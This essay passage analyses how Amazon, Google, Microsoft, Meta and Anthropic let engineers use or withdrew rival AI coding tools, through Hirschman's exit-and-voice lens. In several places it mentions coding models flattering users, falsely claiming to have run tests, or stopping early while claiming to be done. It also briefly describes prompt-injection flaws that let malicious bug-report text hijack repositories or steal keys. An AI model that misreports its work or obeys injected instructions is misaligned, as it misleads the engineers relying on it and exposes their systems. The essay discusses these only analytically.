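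The October memo also gave engineers a better way to complain. Terkowitz wrote that if current AI tools don't benefit someone's work, that is "a finding, not a failing", and he asked engineers in that position to document the reasons and take them to their colleagues and manager. Managers can learn far more about a tool's problems from such a report than from an endorsement of a competitor. But Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the same memo recommends looking at the tenth percentile of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. An engineer who stops using a tool because it doesn't work may therefore be among those managers are watching. Neely, who advises companies on AI, expects these engineers to criticize the tools only in private.

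A more informative figure would be the share of engineers who still chose Kiro for most of their work several months after May, when both rivals were available and nobody was tracking their usage.

### Why Amazon changed its mind

The engineers asked for Claude Code and got it about three months after their thread became public. Tangermann wrote that Amazon had succumbed to their calls. The sequence of events is consistent with that, but Amazon also had commercial reasons to allow Claude Code, and those reasons explain some of the details better.

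One is that Amazon could now run the rival tools on its own systems. Its spokesperson said that with "both Claude Code and Codex running on AWS", it was making more tools available. OpenAI had begun to offer Codex through Bedrock in a limited preview, with Bedrock processing all the customer's data, which would ease Amazon's worry about sending confidential code to another company. Eligible customers could also count their Codex spending towards what they had promised to spend with AWS. Amazon's salespeople therefore wanted customers to buy Codex, and a ban on it at Amazon would have been awkward to explain.

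This accounts well for Codex, which Amazon had marked "Do Not Use" only seven months earlier, but less well for Claude Code. AWS was already selling Claude Code through Bedrock in February, when the engineers complained about having to sell it, yet Amazon kept its restrictions until May. Hosting may have been a condition for letting staff use the tool, but it can't have been enough on its own.

Amazon's financial interests in the two developers have a similar weakness as an explanation. Tangermann put Amazon's investments in competitors, including Anthropic and OpenAI, at tens of billions of dollars, which gives it some reason to want their products to do well. But Amazon already held its $8 billion stake in Anthropic when it steered staff away from Claude Code. If the investments explain the change in May, either they must have changed or executives must have begun to give them more weight.

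Google made a similar reversal, so industry-wide pressures may have mattered too. A company has reason to change its rules, even if its own engineers never complain, when it believes competitors' engineers are working faster with better tools.

The most likely explanation combines several of these. Executives learned from the complaints which tool the engineers wanted and why refusing it looked bad to customers, and the arrangement with Bedrock made it easier to agree. In the game between user and developer, this lowers b, the developer's gain from leaving a complaint unanswered. Complaints that were too small a nuisance to change Amazon's decision in February could therefore have been enough in May. This explanation is a guess, because the reporting doesn't include the discussions among the executives who made the decision.

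### What happened to Kiro

If the complaints decided the matter, the engineers used voice to obtain exit, in the form of access to a competitor. That may have been the best outcome for them, but Kiro could now lose its most demanding critics, as the Nigerian railway had. However, the Kiro team could also learn something from usage, because engineers who stayed with Kiro had a real choice.

Kiro changed over the following months. In August 2026, AWS released Kiro Crew, an open-source system that runs several Kiro agents on tasks such as investigating incidents and sorting support tickets while the developer does something else, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026). In December, AWS added a shared version in which one developer's feedback can benefit the rest of the team. CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces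 and Advanced Bug Detection* reported that AWS also said Kiro's monthly users had increased nearly ninefold in a year. Part of that growth reflects a low starting point, since Amazon opened Kiro to customers worldwide only in November 2025.

These changes are hard to attribute to the complaints. Published accounts don't appear to mention the February thread or any particular criticism from staff. The changes are also large new features, whereas a response to complaints would more likely fix things that annoyed people. Kiro had a fast-growing number of outside customers by then, so the team may have been responding to them or copying competitors. A list of faults that employees reported, with the date Amazon fixed each one, would be better evidence.

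The Kiro team learns from its own use of the tool. Kathy Kam, who leads its engineers, said in an interview for *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that one engineer may run as many as 50 agents at once. Drawing on the interview, Doerrfeld advises tracking rollbacks, where someone undoes a change, and re-prompts, where someone has to instruct the agent again. These counts can reveal dissatisfaction that nobody has reported, including among engineers who have no time to complain. But Kam's engineers build Kiro and can change what they dislike, so their experience is a poor guide to that of engineers elsewhere at Amazon, who have to persuade another team to act.

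The case also has little bearing on whether staff can correct a model's behaviour. Amazon's engineers were asking for a different harness around models from the same developer. A harness can affect conduct, for example by requiring permission before an agent deletes a file, and AI tools reportedly caused outages at Amazon, though the company disputed this. But the published complaints about Kiro were about access and speed. If Claude had flattered engineers or falsely claimed to have run tests, switching from Kiro to Claude Code might have changed very little. As Anthropic's customer, Amazon could have changed Kiro's harness to work around such a fault, but only Anthropic could have retrained the model.

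## Google: Gemini for most engineers, Claude for some, then for all

Amazon's engineers mostly chose between two harnesses around another company's models. Google trains its own models, Gemini, at its AI lab, Google DeepMind, so a complaint from a Google engineer can reach people who can retrain the model.

In April 2026, Google barred most of its employees from using Claude Code and Codex, for security reasons. Employees with a business case could ask for an exception, a former employee said in *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star. Three former employees said some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including teams that worked on Gemini.

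Google also pressed its engineers to use AI. One former employee told Bloomberg that AI use counted in performance reviews, and that engineers who tried the internal tools often couldn't get enough computing power to run them. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that Google ranked teams by how much they used Jetski, its internal coding tool. A team might have ranked low because it disliked Jetski or because it couldn't get enough computing power.

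Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, went further in an internal memo, requiring every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex, multi-step tasks. Some of these engineers were among the few people at Google who could use Claude Code, and it isn't clear whether they had to give it up for those tasks. The former employees who described DeepMind's use of Claude may have left before the memo.

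### The dispute over Steve Yegge's posts

On 13 April, Steve Yegge, a software engineer who used to work at Google, posted about a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years. Willison (2026) reproduced parts of the post and the argument that followed. Yegge wrote that Google's engineers had adopted AI about as much as those at John Deere, the tractor company, with about 20% relying heavily on agents, 20% refusing to use them, and 60% still using chat-style tools. He thought most of the industry looked the same, and that people at Google hadn't noticed how ordinary the company had become because a long hiring freeze had kept out newcomers who could have told them.

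Addy Osmani, an engineering leader at Google, replied on the company's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week, giving an AI agent a task to carry out in several steps. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called the post "completely false" and suggested that Yegge's friend do some actual work. A week later, Yegge wrote that employees from several parts of Google had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed his account. He also relayed claims that DeepMind engineers had threatened to resign if Google took Claude away from them.

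Osmani's figure and Yegge's percentages could both be right. Osmani's 40,000 would include an engineer who ran one agent once a week, but Yegge's heavy users would not. If Google had 100,000 software engineers and half of the 40,000 used agents only occasionally, the other 20,000 would be Yegge's 20%. Osmani's figure also doesn't distinguish engineers who used Gemini from those who used Claude.

The best-supported claim is that Google gave some DeepMind teams a tool it refused to most other engineers. Bloomberg attributed this to three former employees. The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, relaying a later Bloomberg report, said the restriction was still in force that summer. Bloomberg and The Information both reported that some people at Google preferred Anthropic's coding tools. Yegge's percentages rest on his friend's impression, although Bloomberg's sources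 did say some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all.

No independent reporting confirms the threat to resign. Hassabis didn't deny it, but he was answering the earlier post. If the engineers did make the threat, they were using the prospect of job exit to protect tool exit, their ability to use Claude instead of Gemini. That would be a surprising exception, since few people resign over a coding assistant. DeepMind teams did keep Claude, but Google may never have seriously considered taking it away.

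### Whether the ablest users left first

Hirschman's theory predicts that the engineers who care most about quality will be the first to give up a declining tool. Some of the first people at Google to use Claude did have very demanding work, but Google chose them. Engineers elsewhere in the company who cared just as much had to stay with Gemini unless Google granted an exception. Early access to Claude is therefore better evidence of whose work Google thought most urgent than of who was most dissatisfied.

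Some of these early users were also developing Gemini, the model they had partly stopped using. They still had the job of improving it and now knew how a rival handled the same work, whereas a shipper who left the Nigerian railway for trucks had no more reason to think about trains. The Decoder reports that DeepMind formed a new team to improve Gemini's coding partly because Google's researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better. Access to Claude seems to have strengthened their complaints about Gemini.

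It probably also made the complaint less detailed. An engineer who gives a difficult task to Claude doesn't find out where Gemini would have gone wrong. Brin's rule may have restored some of that detail by sending the Gemini team's hardest tasks back to Google's own agents.

Engineers without Claude kept complaining. They were frustrated that Google required them to show they were using AI to become more productive while denying them the tools they thought most effective, according to Infobae, which relays Business Insider's reporting. Their colleagues' access may have strengthened their case by showing that Google could overcome its security concerns when it wanted to. If so, exit reinforced voice, as it did in East Germany in 1989, rather than weakening it, as it did with the Nigerian railway.

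### Leaving for a competitor

Engineers who could not get Claude at Google could get it by joining Anthropic, and several prominent DeepMind researchers moved there in 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, announced his move in June. Days earlier, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had said he was going to OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 5% on the following Monday.

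The departures put far more visible pressure on Google than any complaint about coding tools, but they showed little about what was wrong, because neither man had publicly given a reason when Kahn wrote. Kahn doubted that money was the reason and thought Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity.

Other DeepMind staff told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that people left because of aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public. Former employees cited by The Next Web also named frustration with Google's competitive position. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* found that top researchers across the industry care about computing power and influence over what their lab builds. Some also want to be paid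 well now because they fear AI will soon do more of their work.

No one in these accounts leaves Google in order to use Claude. Senior researchers see Gemini mainly as the product they are developing, and a disappointing product is a better reason to resign than a disappointing tool. People also resign for so many reasons at once that managers can learn no more from a resignation than from a cancelled subscription, unless the person explains.

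Kathy Korevec, who ran Jules, one of at least half a dozen Google coding products, moved to OpenAI in April and explained why in a public post. The Star quotes her describing "Parallel tools. Overlapping surfaces" and capable teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways. Google could act on a criticism this specific, but it was already working to bring its internal coding tools together on one platform, Antigravity, so her post probably didn't prompt that consolidation.

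Google responded to the threat of further departures partly with money. One engineer told Nolan about large retention and equity bonuses for some staff. Such bonuses can keep people from leaving without fixing what was wrong. Hassabis disputed that Google had a problem. In Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*, he said that Google had the largest research staff of any lab and added, "We win our fair share of the top talent."

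Losing customers reduces a company's revenue, but losing researchers may deprive it of the staff who can fix its product. In April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, Jumper had been working on AI coding, the weakness Google was trying to fix. Two months later, he was leaving for the competitor Google was trying to catch. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that some company sources also blamed low morale for part of the delay to the next large Gemini model.

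### A new team, and slow repairs

Sebastian Borgeaud led the team that DeepMind formed in the spring. He had previously run pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for Google's models. The team worked on long programming tasks such as writing software from scratch. Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved.

The researchers' opinion of Anthropic's tools was only one reason for the team. Businesses were paying well for coding tools, and Bloomberg's sources said that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind. The Decoder reports that Brin also saw coding as a step towards AI that could improve itself. Google would probably have formed such a team even if its engineers had been happy.

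Progress was slow. Google changed the data it used to train Gemini, but one of Bloomberg's sources called the results disappointing, according to The Next Web. Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed that date and another in mid-July. By August, Google had delayed the model by two months after internal tests showed that the model still lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*.

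By April at the latest, Google's managers knew about the problem, had a reason to fix it, and could measure it with their own tests. Reuters' sources blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which had left coding with fewer resources. These leaders would have learned little from more complaints about Gemini's coding, although complaints might have helped whoever was arguing for more computing power.

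Complaints might have been more useful a year earlier. One engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding. An engineer who had used a rival's agent could then have warned Google's managers about a problem they had not yet taken seriously. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

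### Claude for every engineer, up to a limit

In September 2026, Google gave all its engineers access to Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, where AI agents write, edit and test code. Each engineer had a personal quota. KultureGeek's *Google ouvre les portes de Claude Opus à ses ingénieurs* points out that this was not general permission to use Claude Code. Infobae reported that a Google spokesperson said Gemini was still "our primary and foundational model" for internal development and that other companies' models were for specialised uses.

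Google's engineers, unlike Amazon's, changed the model but kept the same harness, so if they preferred Claude for a task, the most likely reason was the model itself. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Google may have designed the harness, Antigravity, to suit Gemini. Google also has models trained on its internal code, and these might do better than Claude on that code for reasons that would not help an outside customer.

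As a hypothetical example of what a quota preserves, suppose an engineer has 100 tasks a month and Claude is at least slightly faster than Gemini at all of them.

| Kind of task | Tasks a month | Minutes Claude saves on each | Given to Claude with no limit | Given to Claude with a quota of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini does badly | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini is slower | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
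| Almost no difference | 70 | 1 | 70 | 0 |

With no limit, the engineer gives every task to Claude and saves 570 minutes. The Gemini team learns only that the engineer prefers Claude, and gets no more reports about Gemini. With a quota of 20 Claude tasks, the engineer uses Claude only where it helps most. This still saves 400 minutes, about 70% as much, and Gemini keeps 80 of the 100 tasks. The usage records also point to the kinds of task that Gemini does badly.

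A quota comes close to the limited exit that Hirschman favoured. Engineers still use Gemini for most of their work, so they keep encountering its faults, and they can report how a competitor's model handled a similar task. A quota also wastes much less of their time than a complete ban.

The records would be harder to interpret in practice. Engineers often can't tell in advance which tasks Gemini will fail at, and some will save their quota until the end of the month. If most engineers use up their quota, Google can't tell how much more Claude they wanted. The records also don't show why engineers prefer Claude for certain tasks, so someone still has to ask them. Infobae suggested that Google could use the engineers' choices to see where Gemini needs work, but the spokesperson's published remarks don't mention this. Google may have set the quota mainly to control costs.

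A feature Google later introduced for customers could give more precise information. Since November, paying Antigravity subscribers have been able to choose one model to plan the work and another to carry it out, such as Claude Opus 5.5 to plan and a Gemini model to write the code. If the second model runs into trouble, Antigravity automatically returns the task to the first, according to Mynavi News' *Google Antigravity、AIモデルの役割分担を選択可能に* (2026). If Google's own engineers use this pairing, each return would mark a point where Gemini got stuck.

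Google's reasons for the September change were mixed, as Amazon's were. Its engineers had been asking for competing tools for months, and some of its best-known researchers had left. But the spokesperson explained that the new access matched what Google already offered business customers in Antigravity. As at Amazon, keeping the restriction would have been awkward to explain to those customers. Google had also announced plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon had already relaxed its own rules in May. Gemini's repeated delays may have mattered most, because they ended hope that engineers would soon have a Google model they liked as much.

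### Complaints about what Gemini can do, and about how it acts

The published complaints from Google's staff about Gemini concern capability. Engineers thought it wrote worse code than its competitors or that there wasn't enough computing power to run it. No published account describes an employee complaining that Gemini flattered them, falsely claimed to have tested its code, or did things it had been told not to do.

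Outside developers had a complaint that came slightly closer to being about a model's behaviour. Google had released a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity that used about 45% fewer tokens, and developers noticed that its work became markedly worse when a task was harder than it first appeared. Google then released a revised version with more endurance, as Android Authority's *Google resets Gemini rate limits alongside new Gemini 3.5 Flash model deployment* reported. The developers' complaint was still about the quality of the work, though it would have been about behaviour if the model had stopped early and claimed to have finished.

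Google's employees did raise serious ethical objections, but these were about who would use Gemini and for what, and would have applied even if the model were perfectly honest and obedient. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider, and a group of DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for a union. Nolan reported that Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of internal campaigning that he said achieved nothing.

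Google gained nothing from Gemini's weak coding, so its managers and engineers both wanted to fix it. In the Pentagon dispute, however, Google stood to gain from the deal, and even a researcher who could easily find another job couldn't change the company's decision.

Google's engineers may well have reported dishonest or disobedient behaviour by Gemini in internal bug trackers, where journalists writing about the race with Anthropic would be unlikely to see the reports. The new quota records wouldn't reveal this behaviour either, since an engineer who switches to Claude because Gemini lied about running a test leaves the same record as one who switches because Gemini was slow.

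## Meta and Microsoft: access to a rival's model withdrawn

Meta and Microsoft both gave staff Claude Code, which became very popular, and in 2026 steered them back towards the companies' own tools. Amazon and Google, by contrast, kept most of their engineers away from competing tools at first and later gave them access.

### Microsoft cancels its licences

In December 2025, Microsoft began giving Claude Code to thousands of employees, including designers and project managers. It also offered them GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent from its subsidiary GitHub. Many developers preferred Claude Code. In May 2026, The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences, according to Mint's *Microsoft turns its back on Claude Code*. The Experiences + Devices division, which includes the teams behind Windows and Outlook, had to stop using the tool by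 the end of June.

Rajesh Jha, who ran the division, told staff in a memo that Microsoft had offered both tools to compare them in real work. Claude Code had been "an important part of that learning", he wrote, but Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub". Microsoft encouraged developers to report bugs in Copilot CLI before they lost access to Claude Code, and Jha said GitHub had already improved Copilot CLI significantly in response to Microsoft's feedback.

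These developers could keep using Claude and change only the harness, because Copilot CLI can run Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's and Microsoft's own. But Copilot CLI still lacked significant features that Claude Code had, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, which also draws on The Verge.

It's hard to tell how much work Microsoft lost because of the change. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the rollout of both tools. Engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted throughout the four-month study. The estimate covers command-line agents in general, so it doesn't show what Microsoft lost by replacing one with another. Savelieva also found that first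 use of the tools spread mainly through engineers' social networks, so Claude Code's popularity may partly reflect what people saw their colleagues using.

Microsoft also later cut its spending on Claude. In October, The Information reported that the company had planned to spend at least $1 billion a year on Anthropic's models for its staff and had since reduced this by more than a third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta And Microsoft Reportedly Trim Anthropic Reliance*. In the Cloud and AI division, Microsoft lowered the monthly limit on each person's AI use from $100,000 to about $10,000 in most cases. Kanchwala's summary of the same report, *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, includes Claude models inside Copilot in the $1 billion, so the cut probably affected the use of Claude itself as well as Anthropic's harness. A Microsoft spokesperson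 said engineers were still free to choose other models.

### Meta moves its engineers to MetaCode

Meta had spent months pushing its staff to use more AI. Employees competed on a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked the 250 heaviest users by tokens, and some ran several agents at once to raise their totals. By April, employees had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Information's *Tokenminimizing*. In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees in a memo that it was on course to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use that year. It planned to track spending, set limits, and encourage staff to use in-house tools such as its coding assistant, MetaCode. It also said it would keep giving them access to new outside models.

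By October, the number of Meta employees using Claude Code had fallen to about 30,000, from about 60,000 earlier in the year, while MetaCode had passed 30,000 users. These figures come from The Information's October report, as cited by Asianet Newsable. People Matters' *Microsoft and Meta push employees towards in-house AI tools over Anthropic's Claude* adds that Muse Code, another in-house assistant, had more than 6,000 users and that Meta had cut roughly 10% of its workforce. If Claude Code users lost their jobs at the same rate as other employees, the cuts would account for about 6,000 of the 30,000 drop in users.

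The rest did not necessarily move to MetaCode, because an engineer can use both tools. The MetaCode figure is also hard to interpret, because in early August a Meta manager put the tool's weekly active users at only about 7,000. Either its use grew very quickly in two months, or the later figure includes people who tried it once.

Use doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the number of users. Meta spent more than $105 million on Claude Code in one 28-day period, according to *Meta et Microsoft limitent l'utilisation par leurs employés de l'IA «Claude» d'Anthropic*, a French account of the cutbacks. The article doesn't date the period, but the spending works out at about $1,750 per user for 60,000 users, or $3,500 for 30,000. Meta may mostly have moved its casual users, while the engineers who depended on Claude Code kept it. If so, MetaCode would have gained many users but few of its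 most demanding critics.

Meta set stricter rules for its Applied AI Engineering division, which was improving MetaCode. The Information reported from internal documents that Meta had limited the division's engineers' use of Claude Code and Codex, and had told teams to pause some tasks involving these tools. Its stated fear was that the tools' output could get into Meta's training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies". The limits had been in force since May, according to CBINEWS's *Meta 严禁内部工程师使用 Claude 与 Codex* (2026).

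### Four reasons to close the exit

Cost alone is reason enough to cut back on Claude, even for a company with no model of its own to promote. The Information reported that Uber and ServiceNow, which do not compete to build frontier models, used up their annual budgets for Anthropic's tools in the first few months of 2026. Microsoft's deadline for giving up Claude Code was the last day of its financial year, and The Verge's sources said savings were part of the reason.

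But a company concerned only about cost could set a budget and let engineers choose how to spend it. The Cloud and AI division's limits come close to this. If spending per person there resembles Meta's, a limit of $10,000 a month would affect only the heaviest users. Cost is a weaker explanation for ending the use of a harness when its replacement can run the same Claude models, though Microsoft may have saved on licences.

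The wish for feedback explains that better, and Jha gave it as a reason. Meta went further in seeking it. The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that in July Maher Saba, who ran Applied AI Engineering, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode and to correct its mistakes. Meta gave them coloured badges based on how many changes they contributed. Saba said the corrections had led to more than 800 fixes and had improved the coding of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's latest model. He was judging his own programme, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the corrections from that of Meta's other work on the model.

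A correction is more useful than most complaints because it includes both the model's mistake and a better answer. Meta planned to use the corrections to train its next model, so an engineer could influence that model without persuading a manager that anything was wrong. But a correction to the code may not reveal misbehaviour. If MetaCode writes a faulty function and claims to have tested it, the engineer can submit a repaired function without mentioning the false claim.

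Saba's request also shows that a company can collect this feedback without banning competing tools. An engineer who makes one change a week with MetaCode can still do the rest of the work with Claude Code. The company loses much less time this way than it would under a full mandate, although the engineer may give MetaCode only the week's easiest task.

Security is another reason, but the evidence for it is thinner. Jha listed Microsoft's "security expectations" among the things GitHub could build into Copilot CLI. Claude Code had flaws that could let a project's settings run unauthorised commands and steal access keys, though Anthropic fixed them before they became public. GitHub's tools had a comparable flaw that could let an attacker take over a code repository by putting malicious instructions in a bug report. Switching agents therefore doesn't remove the danger, and both need tight limits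 on what they can do.

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, explains the special rules in Meta's Applied AI division, but it does not explain why Meta would steer its other engineers away from Claude Code, unless their code or corrections were also used for training.

### How a rival's output gets into a new model

Meta was worried about distilling rivals' models by accident, but some distillation is deliberate. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* recounts Elon Musk's admission in April that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

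Applied AI engineers were writing programming challenges to train MetaCode by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a challenge, a test or grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. An engineer with many challenges to write might ask Claude Code for help. If Claude supplied a worked solution and Meta trained its model to imitate it, the model would learn directly from Claude. If Claude wrote only the problem and its tests, the model would copy less but would still learn to meet Claude's standard of a correct answer.

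Claude's output could also enter Meta's training data unintentionally. Engineers who work with Claude Code add what it writes to the company's shared code, and Meta may later train a model on that code. An engineer who finds a mistake by MetaCode may also ask Claude Code for the right answer and submit that as a correction. Corrections are the feedback Meta most wants from its staff, but they could contain Claude's output, which Meta most needs to exclude from training.

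Evaluations create a subtler problem, because a rival's model can influence which product a lab releases even if the lab never trains on its output. For example, a lab might use Claude to write test tasks or mark answers, then release whichever version of its own model scores best. According to The Decoder, Meta's rules bar engineers from using AI output to create test tasks or analyse code, and still require human review.

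Removing such material later is difficult. If 50 engineers write 20 challenges each and two of them use Claude Code, only 40 of the 1,000 challenges contain Claude's work. Unless those two engineers kept records or say so, the lab can't tell which 40. It has to throw away all 1,000 or accept the risk, so pausing the work early may do less damage.

### The licence terms, and what holds staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

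The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing systems. The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) explains that accidental distillation could therefore breach the terms and expose Meta to a lawsuit. The supplier could also cut off access, which might do more immediate damage than a lawsuit because tens of thousands of Meta employees still used Claude Code. Meta could not count on a replacement, since Google had already limited its use of Gemini because Google lacked capacity.

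These terms restrict staff at OpenAI and Anthropic most, since much of their work is building a competing model. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model, and OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A researcher at either lab who had the other's agent write training code would clearly risk breaching those terms.

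In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was standard practice, and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

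Some of OpenAI's staff had therefore been using Claude Code until Anthropic cut them off. Amazon's engineers could ask their own executives for Claude Code and eventually got it, but OpenAI's executives could not restore access however many engineers asked. Anthropic may even have helped OpenAI improve Codex, because engineers who lost Claude Code had more reason to complain about Codex to the colleagues building it.

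Less is known about Anthropic's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety in 2025 and published the results that August, so some employees at each lab had used the other's models. The tests reveal little about whether Anthropic's engineers ever chose OpenAI's models for their daily work.

Standard terms may not bind every large customer in the same way. Some of the DeepMind teams that used Claude were building Gemini, a direct competitor. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, may have negotiated different terms, although this is a guess.

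Employees can also lose a tool they have no complaint about because of a dispute between firms. In July 2026, Alibaba told employees to stop using Claude Code and switch to Qoder, its own coding platform, according to People Matters' *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code*, which relays a Reuters report. A month earlier, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distilling its models. Developers then found that Claude Code could check a user's time zone and connection and add subtle markers to prompts. This could help Anthropic identify users in China, where it restricts access. An Anthropic employee said it was an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect the models from distillation. Nothing in the report suggests that Alibaba wanted more feedback on Qoder or that its engineers preferred it.

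### Whether staff complained more afterwards

No published evidence shows whether complaints about Copilot CLI or MetaCode changed after the companies restricted Claude. According to the French account, Microsoft's lower spending limits frustrated some engineers who had been freer to experiment with models, but that frustration was about the limits and isn't evidence of faults in Copilot CLI. Saba's 800 fixes don't show a change in complaints either, because Meta had asked for corrections and rewarded people who sent them.

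Even a rise in complaints would be hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 developers use Copilot CLI and send 50 bug reports a month. After Microsoft withdraws Claude Code, 3,000 developers use Copilot CLI and send 150 a month. GitHub gets three times as many reports, but each developer is no more likely to complain than before. The number of reports per developer could also rise only because the new users are more demanding, even if the existing users complain as often as before.

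A better test would follow the same developers over time. Microsoft could count bug reports per hour of Copilot CLI use among developers who used both tools before June, and compare those in Experiences + Devices with similar developers elsewhere who kept Claude Code. If people complain more when they cannot leave, as airline passengers seemed to, the rate should rise more in Experiences + Devices. Microsoft would also have to check whether GitHub had fixed the reported faults, since developers may stop reporting them if they are ignored.

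The content of the reports may matter more than their number. Many Microsoft developers had used Claude Code for about six months, so they could tell GitHub exactly which feature they missed and how it had worked. An engineer who had never been allowed to use a competing tool would find that much harder. Microsoft may have received better-informed complaints by allowing exit before withdrawing access than it would have by banning the tool from the start. That advantage will fade as Claude Code changes and the developers' knowledge of it becomes outdated.

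The published complaints and requests for feedback at both companies are about features, cost and code quality. None describes an engineer objecting that an in-house assistant lied, flattered or disobeyed instructions. As at Amazon, developers who switched harnesses but kept using Claude would have seen little change in such faults.

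## Anthropic: staff as loyal early users of Claude

Anthropic's engineers use by default the same tool that Microsoft and Meta took away from many of their engineers. Many of Anthropic's staff admire it, whereas staff at Amazon and Google complained because they wanted a competitor's product. Hirschman expected such loyalty to make people complain, while his critics expected it to keep them silent.

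Anthropic's staff had some choice of tools, at least in 2025. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Claude Code* that year, Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, was asked about competing products such as Cursor and answered, "We use all these tools in-house, too." Cursor can run Claude, so an engineer who used it did not necessarily stop using Claude. Switching to OpenAI's models was harder because of OpenAI's restrictions on competitors.

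Colleagues also expected people to use the in-house tool. In Every's *Transcript*, an interview from late 2025, Cherny recalled that the colleague helping him settle in at Anthropic rejected his first code change because he had written it by hand. Cherny then tried the in-house assistant of the time, a slow predecessor of Claude Code, and was amazed that it worked. He told the story as a joke against himself, but a newcomer treated that way soon learns what is expected, even without a mandate.

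### How complaints reach the people who build Claude

Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager, told Every that 70–80% of Anthropic's technical staff used the tool every day. Her team released new features to staff before customers, and somebody posted in the internal feedback channel about every five minutes. The team used the posts to judge whether people liked a feature, whether it had bugs, and whether to withdraw it.

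One post every five minutes comes to 96 in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 people used Claude Code daily, each would post about once every two working weeks. Wu's figures were rough, and she had a product to promote. She didn't say how many posts were complaints or how many led to a change.

In Cherny's own example of a repair, he was tired of switching between two terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, so he asked Claude for ideas and added a shortcut for running a command inside Claude Code. He could change the product himself, so he didn't need to complain or convince anybody that the problem mattered. Wu, by contrast, began as an ordinary user. She was analysing data with Claude Code and sent Cherny so much feedback that he asked for her when the team needed a product manager.

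By 2026, Anthropic was also watching which features its staff abandoned. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Wu said that a feature had to reach a set number of active users, and keep enough of them, before its general release, though she didn't reveal the thresholds. Some early customers also tried features in advance, and Wu wanted their feedback to be as brutal as possible.

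This gives staff a small form of exit. An employee can stop using a poor feature without giving up Claude Code, and the team sees the drop in use and may learn the reason from the feedback channel. Managers can also learn from usage that they misjudged a feature. Wu saw little need for one that lets people control a laptop session from their phone, until she found how many people used it every night from the couch.

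But if the model tends to overstate what it has done, staff can't drop that tendency and keep using the rest of the model. A feature could also pass the test because people keep using it for the flattery.

Claude now deals with some complaints itself. Claude Tag, a version that works in the office chat program Slack, can watch a channel for bug reports, write a fix for each, and alert the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. Wu said the internal version produced 65% of her product engineering team's pull requests, but didn't say how many of those began as complaints. When a fix takes so little effort, a mild complaint may be enough to get one. But if Claude can't fix the problem, the employee still needs a person's attention, and it is hard to pressure a bot by complaining repeatedly.

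A fault in the model itself may require retraining. Cherny told Every that Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code, see what works and what doesn't, and can improve it. Wu told Willison that her team and the training teams work closely together and often discuss what the next models should be able to do. Neither answer included an example of a staff complaint that changed how Anthropic trained a model.

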